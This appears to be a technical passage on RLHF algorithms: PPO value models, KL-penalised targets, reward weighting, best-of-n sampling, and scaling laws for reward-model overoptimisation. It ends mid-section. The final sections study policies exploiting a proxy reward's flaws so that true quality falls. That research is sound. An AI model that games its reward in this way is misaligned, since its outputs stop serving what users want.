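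The best λ for the policy was 0.99, which gave 41.9%, while λ = 1 gave 29.4%. Ahmadian and colleagues had found the opposite on short responses. Response length plausibly explains some of the difference, since the noise that a lower λ reduces builds up over a response. It can't explain all of it, because *Start Classifying* (2026), which also trains on mathematics, found that λ = 1 worked best for its policy.

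*VAPO* lets the policy's λ depend on the response's length *l*:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\, l}$$

The formula gives 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. It spreads credit over a window of about 5% of the response, so the window grows from 20 tokens to 500. In the 10,000-token response, the final reward's weight at the first token is still only about two billionths. The longer window reduces the policy's dependence on the value model but doesn't remove it.

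The method also includes four changes unrelated to the value model. The table shows AIME 2024 scores for the full method, for versions with one change removed, and for three other methods. DAPO is an improved form of GRPO.

| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| GRPO | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate λ for the value model | 33 |
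| Without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Without a higher upper limit on the clip | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Without extra supervised training on correct responses | 54 |
| Without several responses per prompt | 55 |

Repairing the value model helped most. Without pretraining it, the run collapsed much as plain PPO had. Part of the improvement came from supervised training on the policy's own correct responses, which is rejection-sampling fine-tuning inside PPO, so the result doesn't simply favour PPO over selection. Without this training, the method still beat DAPO by 4 points. Sampling 16 responses to each of 512 prompts also worked better than sampling one response to each of 8,192, so grouping helped even with a value model. Three runs of the full method all peaked at scores of 60 or 61.

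### Where to start the value model

Earlier findings on how to initialise the value model seem to conflict. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that uses simulated human feedback, found the reward model a much better starting point than the supervised model. In the PPO-max study, Zheng and colleagues found that both converged to similar results and that pretraining the value model helped. Yuan and colleagues found that starting from the reward model without pretraining made the run fail.

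Response length could explain much of this. In a short response, the bias has few tokens over which to build up, and the value model can correct itself before the bias does much damage. Pretraining the value model also makes its starting point less important. *VAPO* still initializes the value model from a reward model, but trains it for 50 steps before updating the policy.

Yuan and colleagues' experiments suggest that pretraining teaches the value model which tokens help, as well as correcting the scale of its predictions. The loss dropped quickly and then declined slowly, and they interpret the slow decline as this learning. After 100 steps of PPO, the AIME score was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspected overfitting in the 150-step run. Developers may need to tune the amount of pretraining for each task.

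### Value models that miss the turning points

By 2026, researchers were asking whether the value model learns anything useful about individual steps, even with these repairs. If λ = 1 and the only reward comes at the end, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value model's prediction at that token. Neighbouring tokens' advantages therefore differ only by the change in that prediction. If the value model predicts the same number throughout a response, every token gets the same credit, as in GRPO, but PPO still needs a second network.

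In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that trained value models' predictions barely changed between steps of a response, even though estimates of the true value often jumped or fell sharply. They call this value flattening. To estimate the true value, they stopped responses partway, sampled several continuations from each stopping point and calculated the share of correct answers. In a simulated maze where they could compute the true values, the flattening got worse as the maze grew.

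They trace part of it to the loss. With λ = 1, the target is the same final reward *R* at every token. For predictions *v*₁ to *v*_T with average *v̄*, the loss is the squared error of the average plus the variance of the predictions:

$$\text{loss} = (R - \bar v)^2 + \text{Var}(v_1, \dots, v_T)$$

Suppose the value model's predictions rise from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 and the final reward is 1. The loss is 0.31, of which 0.06 comes from the variation between predictions. Predicting 0.5 all three times would lower the loss to 0.25, even if the rise reflected real progress. *Start Classifying* notes that over enough responses, the true success probabilities still minimise the average loss, so the flattening is a failure of learning in practice rather than an error in the target. Li and colleagues add that neighbouring tokens share almost all of their context, so their updates are nearly identical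 and pull their predictions together.

One remedy trains the value model at only three well-separated points in each response, although the model still makes a prediction at every token. Its squared error against the sampled estimates fell by 36% at 30% of the way through a response, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%. The resulting policies, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, also did better on reasoning tests.

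Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether the value model's prediction moves in the same direction as the estimated chance of success. It did no better than guessing, and its accuracy fell from 50.3% to 45.9% during training. One response included the false claim that an equation had only one solution. At that step, the estimated chance of success fell by 0.99, but the value model's prediction rose by 0.04.

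Their method, tracking-value PPO, builds each prediction by adding up contributions from the tokens so far:

$$\hat V_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\Big)$$

The function *f* is the network's output at each position, and σ turns the total into a probability. Bayes' rule motivates this design. If a response has a 50% chance of success and its next token is twice as likely in successful responses as in failed ones, the odds double from 1:1 to 2:1 and the chance rises to 67%. Each token adds its own amount to the log odds.

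With the new value model design, average scores on mathematics tests were higher than plain PPO's by 7.0 points for a 4B model and 8.4 points for an 8B model. In a controlled test with a fixed policy, the new design predicted the direction of change correctly only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard value model trained with the same loss. The confidence intervals overlapped, and such a small improvement may not explain the whole gain in the policy's scores.

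### Changing the form of the prediction

*Start Classifying* keeps the usual PPO update but trains the value model as a classifier, which assigns probabilities to 101 bins covering the range of possible returns. During training, the target distribution spreads its probability over the bins nearest the actual return. PPO uses the average of the predicted distribution as the value.

The experiment compared this design with a strong PPO baseline that already included value pretraining, several responses per prompt and other recent improvements. On five sets of mathematics problems, the design raised a 7B model's average accuracy from the baseline's 15.9% to 18.7%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 38.5% to 48.1%. That share was 40.7% before training, so the better value model seems to have preserved solutions that the baseline lost. With only two bins, the share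 was 45.7%, but average accuracy was 15.5%, slightly below the baseline, so predicting success or failure as a class explains only part of the benefit.

Poor calibration helps explain why rare solutions disappear. Suppose a partial solution has a 10% chance of success but the value model predicts 30%. A success then gets an advantage of 0.7 instead of 0.9, and each failure gets −0.3 instead of −0.1. These errors make each batch noisier, and a batch may contain very few successes.

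A proposal that needs more compute lets the value model reason before it predicts. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained standard value models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy. The larger models were no more accurate than the small ones, and results varied widely across ten random seeds at each size. They argue from complexity theory that a single pass through a network may be unable to compute some value functions, however large the network. The theory concerns worst cases, so it doesn't prove that this limit applies to ordinary mathematics problems, but the lack of improvement with size is consistent with such a limit.

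A generative value model reads a partial solution, writes an analysis and rates the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10, once for each segment of the response rather than for each token. The prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because the same partial solution may be promising for one model and hopeless for another. Even GPT-5 predicted values poorly without enough information about the policy. The value model learned the format from GPT-5's written analyses and was then trained on actual outcomes. It predicted values more accurately than standard value models and led to better policies than PPO or methods without a value model. But generating an analysis for every segment adds the kind of extra computation that GRPO and RLOO were meant to avoid.

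### Applying the repairs to learned rewards

All four 2026 studies train on binary rewards from verifiers, so their gains may not transfer directly to a reward model. The two faults that Yuan and colleagues found also apply to RLHF, because it commonly uses the same starting point for the value model and the same λ. Both faults matter more in long chat responses than in short summaries. Pretraining the value model and using λ = 1 for it are reasonable changes for long responses, and neither requires a binary reward.

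The newer designs need more adaptation. Tracking-value PPO assumes that a value is a probability of success, but a learned score may run from −4 to 4. The generative model's 0-to-10 scale doesn't fit such scores either. Classification can handle continuous scores if they stay within the range chosen for the bins. Training at a few separated points in the response should also work, although a KL penalty on each token would make the targets differ slightly from point to point.

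Value models are safer than extra rewards for individual steps in one respect. Shan and colleagues note that a value model serves as a baseline and doesn't change what the policy is trained to maximise on average, so the policy has less to gain from exploiting its errors. The objective is exactly unchanged only at λ = 1, and a baseline doesn't protect against errors in the reward itself. With a learned reward, a more accurate value model could help the policy find the reward model's flaws sooner, so developers would still need the KL penalty, which Yuan and colleagues switched off.

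## What reweighting samples does, worked on a small example

Ahmadian and colleagues compared PPO-style updates with training on the best samples by examining the resulting models. A toy model with three possible responses to one prompt allows the same comparison by arithmetic. Response A has probability 0.70 under the reference model and reward 0, B has probability 0.25 and reward 1, and C has probability 0.05 and reward 3. The reference model's average reward is therefore 0.40.

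### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Without the penalty, the best policy would write C every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse doesn't depend on a faulty reward or poor exploration. Even a perfect reward has its maximum at one response, or at a few tied ones. With the penalty, the best policy spreads its probability according to an exact formula:

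$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Statisticians call this an exponentially tilted distribution. The constant *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one.

The proof takes two steps. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

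$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique maximizer. Korbak and colleagues prove this for β = 1, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for any β.

At β = 1, the factors e^*r* are 1, 2.72 and 20.1. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.700, 0.680 and 1.004, which sum to 2.384. Dividing by that sum gives target probabilities of 0.294 for A, 0.285 for B and 0.421 for C. At β = 0.5, the target probabilities are 0.031 for A, 0.081 for B and 0.888 for C.

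Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the target is the posterior. The reference model's odds of C against A are 1 to 14. The evidence multiplies them by 20.1, so the posterior odds are 1.43 to 1. This reading usefully separates rewards that define the wrong target from training that fails to reach the right one. They concede that it helps little in choosing settings such as β.

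Under the formula, every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability in the target, but that probability can be tiny. At β = 0.1, the target gives A a probability of about one in a trillion. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the stronger conclusion that a KL penalty rules out collapse, which is true only in the narrow sense that none of these probabilities reaches zero.

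### Two ways to reach the same target

A real model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute *Z*, so developers have to approximate the target from samples. PPO samples from the current policy and follows the gradient of *J*. It would reach π\* given enough training and a policy flexible enough to represent it.

Reward-weighted regression samples from the reference model instead. It gives each sample a weight of e^(*r*/β) and runs supervised fine-tuning:

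$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \log \pi(y)\big]$$

A typical set of 1,000 samples contains 700 copies of A, 250 of B and 50 of C. At β = 1, their total weights are 700, 680 and 1,004. Supervised training fits the policy to their shares of the total weight, which are 29.4%, 28.5% and 42.1%, the same as the target probabilities.

If β is too large, the weights hardly differ. In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) normalised rewards to a standard deviation of 1 and set β to 5. A response one standard deviation above the mean then had a weight of 1.22, and one a standard deviation below had 0.82. Some of their data came from preference pairs, including the responses people had rejected, so the model trained on many bad responses at nearly full weight. It did worse than their model trained by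 ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the nearly equal weights are a likely reason.

### Best-of-*n* gives a different distribution

In best-of-4 sampling, A comes out only if all four samples are A, which has a probability of 0.70⁴ = 0.240. The four samples contain no C with a probability of 0.95⁴ = 0.815, so the result is B with a probability of 0.815 − 0.240 = 0.574 (after rounding) and C with a probability of 0.185. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula. If *F*(*y*) is the chance that one sample scores no higher than *y*, and *F*⁻(*y*) the chance that it scores strictly lower, then

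$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^{-}(y)^n$$

The table compares several distributions, including the one that results from keeping every sample with a reward above 0.

| Distribution | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.421 | 1.55 | 0.680 |
| Target, β = 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.081 | 0.888 | 2.74 | 2.367 |
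| Best-of-4 | 0.240 | 0.574 | 0.185 | 1.13 | 0.464 |
| Samples with reward above 0 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 1.33 | 1.204 |

Best-of-4 favours B because it uses only the order of the rewards. If C's reward were 1.1 instead of 3, C's share of the β = 1 target would fall to 0.098, but best-of-4 would still return it 18.5% of the time. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz et al., 2024) approximates best-of-*n* as an exponential tilt on each response's win rate against the original model instead of its reward. Counting ties as wins, B's win rate is 95% and C's is 100%, so best-of-4 multiplies their probabilities by fairly similar factors, 2.3 and 3.7. The β = 1 target multiplies them by 1.1 and 8.4.

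A tilted policy has the highest average reward possible at its divergence. With β at about 1.16, it has the same divergence as best-of-4, 0.464 nats, but its average reward is 1.32, compared with 1.13 for best-of-4. Best-of-*n* looks worse here than it usually is because the example's three responses are so probable. Beirami and colleagues cite later work in which best-of-*n* comes close to the best trade-off between win rate and divergence when every response is very unlikely.

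When the reward only distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, best-of-*n* matches a tilted distribution exactly, since both methods multiply the probability of every correct answer by one factor and of every wrong answer by another. Chow and colleagues give these factors in terms of the failure rate. Best-of-4 corresponds to a β of 0.37 for a model that fails a problem half the time and 0.64 for one that fails 90% of the time, so the same *n* gives a weaker tilt on harder problems.

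### The divergence of best-of-*n*

To compare best-of-*n* with trained policies at a given KL divergence, many researchers, including Stiennon and colleagues, used the formula

$$\text{KL}\big(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami and colleagues proved that the right-hand side is only an upper bound. For *n* = 4 the bound is 0.636 nats, while the actual divergence in the example is 0.464. The gap can grow without limit. If a model has two equally likely responses, the divergence of best-of-*n* cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but at *n* = 100 the bound is 3.62.

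The formula fails when the same response is likely to appear more than once among the *n* samples, because duplicates add no new options to choose from. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If no response is more probable than one in a million, the error at *n* = 64 is at most about 0.008 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 nats. The formula is therefore safe for long, varied responses but unreliable for short answers or for a model that has already become repetitive. For such cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the reference model's probability for the response that best-of-*n* selects.

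### How many samples the weights use up

Reward weighting matches the target on average, but a few heavily weighted samples can dominate the training data. The effective sample size measures this. It is the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

At β = 1, the 1,000 samples in the example have an effective sample size of about 250. At β = 0.5, C's weight rises to 403, compared with 1 for A, and the effective sample size falls to 63. The policy then learns almost entirely from the 50 copies of C. With a real model, the samples that dominate would be 50 different responses or, at a low enough β, a single response.

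The number of samples that reweighting needs for each effective one grows exponentially with the target's KL divergence from the reference model. In a large sample, it is at least e^KL. At the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set for cheerful continuations, that would be at least 22,000 samples for each effective one.

PPO can move the policy further because it draws new samples as the policy changes. Suppose a first round of reweighting at β = 1 has brought the policy to the target of 0.294, 0.285 and 0.421. A new set of 1,000 samples now contains about 421 copies of C instead of 50. Reweighting these samples at β = 1 again leads to the β = 0.5 target, since multiplying by e^*r* twice is the same as multiplying by e^(2*r*). The effective sample size is about 527, compared with 63 for reaching the same target directly from the original samples. PPO takes much smaller steps, so each one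 reduces the effective sample size even less.

Reward weighting and rejection-sampling fine-tuning gain the same benefit if run in rounds with fresh samples. But each round starts from the previous round's policy, and nothing keeps the policy close to the original model. After five rounds at β = 1, the effective β is 0.2 and C has 99.98% of the probability. PPO's KL penalty always compares the policy with the same frozen model, so the target policy stays the same however long the run lasts.

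None of these methods can reward a response that the model didn't write. C is missing from 4% of the reference model's batches of 64 samples, and a one-in-a-million response is missing from 99.9% of batches of 1,000. Such a response may still become more likely, because training on similar responses changes parameters that they share, or because PPO first finds intermediate responses that score better than average. *SAGE* (2026) describes this limit for training with verifiers. The KL-penalised update multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so probability builds up on solutions that were already common, and rare lines of reasoning stay underexplored.

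### The updates side by side

All of these methods raise or lower log probabilities, and *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) writes the gradients of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the same form. For samples *i* and tokens *t*, one formula covers them all:

$$g = \sum_i \sum_t w_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

Only the weights differ. For the three responses they are:

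| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on all samples | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Selection of rewards above 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward weighting, β = 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 20.1 |
| PPO, first step | −0.40 | 0.60 | 2.60 |

The PPO row assumes λ = 1 and a value model that predicts the average reward, 0.40, at every token. In a real run, the weights also differ between tokens of the same response. The KL penalty is zero at the first step because the policy still equals the reference model.

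Subtracting 0.40 from each reward doesn't change the first step on average. Giving every sampled response the same extra weight raises each one in proportion to how often the policy already produces it, and these changes cancel out. The subtraction does change the step for individual batches. About 24% of batches of four contain only A. On those batches, reward weighting and training on the best of the four would both make A more likely. PPO makes A less likely, which moves probability to B and C even though neither was in the batch.

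Negative weights therefore let PPO learn from a batch of failures, and Lambert lists this kind of feedback among the reasons RLHF is more flexible than instruction fine-tuning. But a negative weight only makes a response less likely, without identifying a better one. The lost probability goes mostly to responses that are already likely, as Chow and colleagues note. At each token, the update raises the scores of the other candidates in proportion to their current probabilities, so if the most likely alternative is also bad, the update mainly makes that bad alternative more likely.

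They can also destabilise training, as Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain. Suppose that a developer trains repeatedly on a fixed set of samples, with a reward of +1 for good responses and −1 for bad ones. The update then maximises

$$\sum_{y\ \text{good}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{bad}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y)$$

where μ is the distribution that produced the samples. The good responses pull the policy towards μ's distribution over them, and the pull ends when it gets there. The bad responses push without end. Cutting a bad response's probability from 1% to 0.01% improves the objective by a certain amount, and cutting it from 0.01% to 0.0001% improves it by the same amount again. The parameters keep moving to suppress responses that the policy no longer writes, and the damage spreads to everything else.

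Fresh samples prevent this, because a response that has become rare seldom appears in them. When PPO reuses a batch, its clip gives some protection but also limits how much PPO can learn from that batch. Le Roux and colleagues suggest multiplying a bad response's weight by π/μ, capped at 1, so that a response at a tenth of its original probability has a tenth of its original weight. Good responses keep their full weight. In their tests with Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, REINFORCE without a correction got worse as the policy moved away from the data, and PPO stopped improving.

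Selection avoids the problem by giving bad responses a weight of zero. Its objective has a maximum, so training is stable. But Le Roux and colleagues point out that the policy stays closer to the model that wrote the samples and soon needs new samples to improve further.

### Why training on filtered samples raises the reward

Supervised fine-tuning on selected responses doesn't follow the gradient of the average reward beyond the first step, yet it usually increases the reward. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, give a short proof of why. Let *u*(*y*) = π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*) be the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. The policy's average reward is an average over the reference model's samples, with each reward multiplied by *u*. For any positive number, *u* ≥ 1 + log *u*. If no reward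 is negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u\,r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r\,(1 + \log u)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r \log \pi\big] + \text{constant}$$

The last expectation is supervised fine-tuning with each sample weighted by its reward. If the reward is 1 for samples that pass a filter and 0 for the rest, this is ordinary fine-tuning on the samples that pass. The average reward is then the model's chance of writing a response that passes, so training maximises a lower bound on that chance.

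The two sides are equal at the start of training, when *u* = 1 for every response. Any policy that raises the bound above its starting value must also have a higher average reward than the reference model. But the bound loosens as the policy moves away from the reference model. At the β = 1 target in the example, C's ratio is 8.43, while 1 + log *u* is 3.13. The true average reward there is 1.55, and the bound is 0.75. Once the policy has changed, a further rise in the bound doesn't guarantee a further rise in the average reward.

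Fully maximising the bound in the example gives each response a share proportional to its reference probability times its reward, which is 0 for A, 0.625 for B and 0.375 for C. The average reward is then 1.75. Sampling from this policy and repeating the process raises the average to 2.29, because the new bound is tight at the new policy. *BRiTE* (Zhong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning as a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm that alternates between building a lower bound and maximising it. With a fixed pass mark, however, more rounds stop helping once every response passes. A filter that keeps B and C would leave the policy at 0.833 for B and 0.167 for C unless the developer raised the mark.

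Requiring non-negative rewards is a problem for learned rewards, because their zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every reward in the example doesn't change which responses are better, but the weights become 10, 11 and 13. Maximising the bound would then raise the average reward, on the original scale, only from 0.40 to 0.45. Exponential weights avoid this problem because an added constant cancels when the weights are normalised, but their bound is on the average of e^(*r*/β) rather than the average reward. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. That makes some rewards negative, so the inequality no longer holds for them and only an approximation remains.

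Other researchers have tried to tighten the bound. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) adds importance weights to the selected samples and reports better results than plain fine-tuning. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) studies an earlier method that multiplies each example's loss by the probability the policy currently gives it. This provably tightens the bound, but it favours examples to which the policy already gives high probability, so training concentrates on fewer and fewer of them.

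The results vary by subject. With 10,000 training examples in mathematics, the reweighted method averaged 27.8%, against 16.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. On medical questions, with a different base model, it scored 29.2%, below the 31.4% that model scored before fine-tuning. Adding a KL penalty towards the base model raised the medical score to 42.0% and the mathematics average slightly, to 28.8%. The training examples came from existing datasets, so the experiment doesn't test fine-tuning on a model's own samples. It suggests that a tighter bound helps little if nothing keeps the policy close to the base model.

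### Covering the target or concentrating on part of it

PPO and reward weighting can share the target π\*, but PPO's KL-penalised objective minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π\*), while reward-weighted fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence, KL(π\*‖π). Both divergences are zero at the target, so the direction doesn't matter if the policy can represent π\* exactly and trains to convergence.

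The choice between PPO and reweighting matters when the policy can't match the target distribution. Suppose the target gives a probability of 0.499 to each of two good replies, "yes thanks" and "oui merci", and 0.001 to each of the mixtures, "yes merci" and "oui thanks". If the policy has to choose each word independently, it can't produce both good replies without also producing the mixtures.

| Policy | KL(π‖π\*), reverse | KL(π\*‖π), forward |
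|---|---|---|
| Each word is English half the time | 2.42 | 0.68 |
| Each word is English 99% of the time | 0.71 | 3.91 |

The reverse divergence favours the policy that nearly always answers in English. It averages over the policy's own responses, so it heavily penalises responses that are unlikely under the target but hardly penalises leaving out a good alternative. The forward divergence averages over the target's responses, so it favours the policy that covers both languages, even though half of that policy's replies mix them.

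A real language model chooses each word based on the previous ones, so it could represent this target easily. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) notes that flexible models may weaken both tendencies, but that the two objectives can still give different results in practice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the problem gets worse as β falls. The ideal policy for right-or-wrong rewards would keep all valid responses in their original proportions. The paper predicts qualitatively that if the model can't represent that policy, a small β will push it towards a few valid responses that it can produce reliably.

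*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) observes that minimising forward divergence directly requires samples from the target, which nobody can draw, so it approximates the divergence within groups of responses to the same prompt. Reward weighting instead reweights samples from the reference model, which reduces the effective sample size. With 63 effective samples out of 1,000, a policy may fail to cover the target because the data doesn't cover it.

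Selection also uses the forward direction, but its target is the distribution of the samples that passed the filter. If developers keep only the best response to each prompt, that distribution is narrow, and a policy trained to cover it becomes narrow too. A filter that keeps every acceptable response preserves more variety, but like the filter that keeps both B and C, it doesn't distinguish acceptable responses from excellent ones.

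## Overoptimisation of the reward under PPO and best-of-n

The toy example treated every reward as correct. A learned reward overrates some responses, and both PPO and best-of-*n* favour those. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* explains that, unlike in ordinary overfitting, the scores also rise on held-out prompts, but they stop tracking what users want.

Stiennon and colleagues had seen quality rise and then fall in this way, but each point on their curve required many human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model, which made it practical to measure the effect in detail.

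### A reward model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as the stand-in, which they call the gold model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of these comparisons and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy, by PPO and by best-of-*n*, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model. PPO ran without a KL penalty in all but one experiment.

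The gold scores were shifted so that the initial policy averaged 0, and rescaled to a variance of 1. A gain of 1 is therefore one standard deviation of the gold model's scores.

### The two fitted curves

Let *d* be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score followed one formula under best-of-*n* and another under PPO:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

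Each method has its own α and β, which Gao and colleagues fitted to the data. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. In both formulas, a larger β makes the curve bend down sooner.

The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola. Its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero at *d* = α/2β, where the gold score peaks at α²/4β. The score falls back to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence. The PPO curve bends more gently because log *d* grows slowly. Its slope is α − β − β log *d*, so it peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β*d*. The score returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

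The worked example in the table uses illustrative coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*n*, and α = 0.45 and β = 0.15 for PPO.

| KL divergence (nats) | *n* that reaches it | Gold score, best-of-*n* | Gold score, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 0.97 |
| 55 | out of reach | – | 1.11 |
| 200 | out of reach | – | 0.74 |

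Best-of-*n* peaks at 4 nats and PPO at 55. PPO's peak is also very sensitive to its fitted coefficients, so a small error in them can produce a large error in the predicted stopping point. Lowering β by a fifth would move PPO's peak from 55 to 245 nats and raise its height from 1.11 to 1.88. The same change for best-of-*n* would move the peak from 4 to 6.25 nats and raise its height from 1.00 to 1.25.

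Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, but they tested the best-of-*n* formula on new data. They chose it using values of *n* up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results well for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it can't be right for very small *d*. Alternatives without this defect either predicted results less well at larger divergences or needed an extra constant.

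The rise and fall of PPO's curve is better established than its logarithmic form, which later work leaves in some doubt. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the PPO formula to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a parabola in KL divergence, but a parabola in *d*, the shape Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-*n*, fitted about as well as the formula.

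### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores and were harder to exploit. For PPO, one value of α fitted all proxy sizes, while β fell as the proxy grew. For best-of-*n*, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. A developer could therefore fit the curves on small reward models and predict the peak gold score for a larger one.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 brought it to 0.655. The gold scores after optimisation followed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss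 are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of data. That would make held-out loss a useful early check.

Overoptimisation was similar in the two policy sizes tested. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2B policy and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy did not seem to exploit the proxy's flaws sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

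### Why KL divergence is a poor common scale

PPO needed far more KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-*n* did for the same gain, as Stiennon and colleagues had briefly reported. Doubling *n* adds at most 0.69 nats, because best-of-*n* only chooses among the initial policy's responses. PPO changes the policy again at every step, and without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues calculated best-of-*n*'s divergence with the usual formula, which gives an upper bound, so the true gap is at least as wide as the calculated one.

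The extra divergence doesn't mean that PPO optimised the proxy harder. Suppose a policy learns to begin every response with a phrase that the initial policy used one time in 20, and the phrase doesn't affect either reward model's score. This change alone adds 3 nats of KL divergence, as much as best-of-54. A policy can also change its behaviour substantially at a small KL divergence if the changes are well targeted. KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of one method, but Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare different methods.

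The proxy's score is a better common scale because both methods optimise it. The gold scores of PPO and best-of-*n* looked much more alike when plotted against it. On this task, PPO had a lower gold score than best-of-*n* at low proxy scores, but its gold score peaked higher.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

In the one experiment that used a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues varied its coefficient with a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B proxy reward model. Runs that reached the same divergence from the initial policy had the same gold score, with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping early.

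The penalised policy had a higher *proxy* score at that divergence, so the two runs had not learned the same thing. In a forum discussion of leogao's post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, which summarises the paper, a reader asked why. The respondent guessed that penalised runs take many more steps to cover the same distance, and that the policy may exploit the proxy further during those extra steps. The researchers had not measured how different the policies were. They were also less confident in this result than in the others, because it changed with PPO's settings.

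Zheng and colleagues, who called the penalty critical in the PPO-max study, don't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues. They compared runs over training time, and a penalty that halts the drift will look much better than no penalty once the unpenalised run has collapsed. Gao and colleagues compared runs at equal divergence. A developer who could measure true quality could get the same result without the penalty by stopping training at the right moment, but in practice nobody has a gold score.

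PPO's clip also slows divergence from the initial policy, apparently without the extra exploitation that came with the explicit penalty. Gao and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

### Why the true score falls

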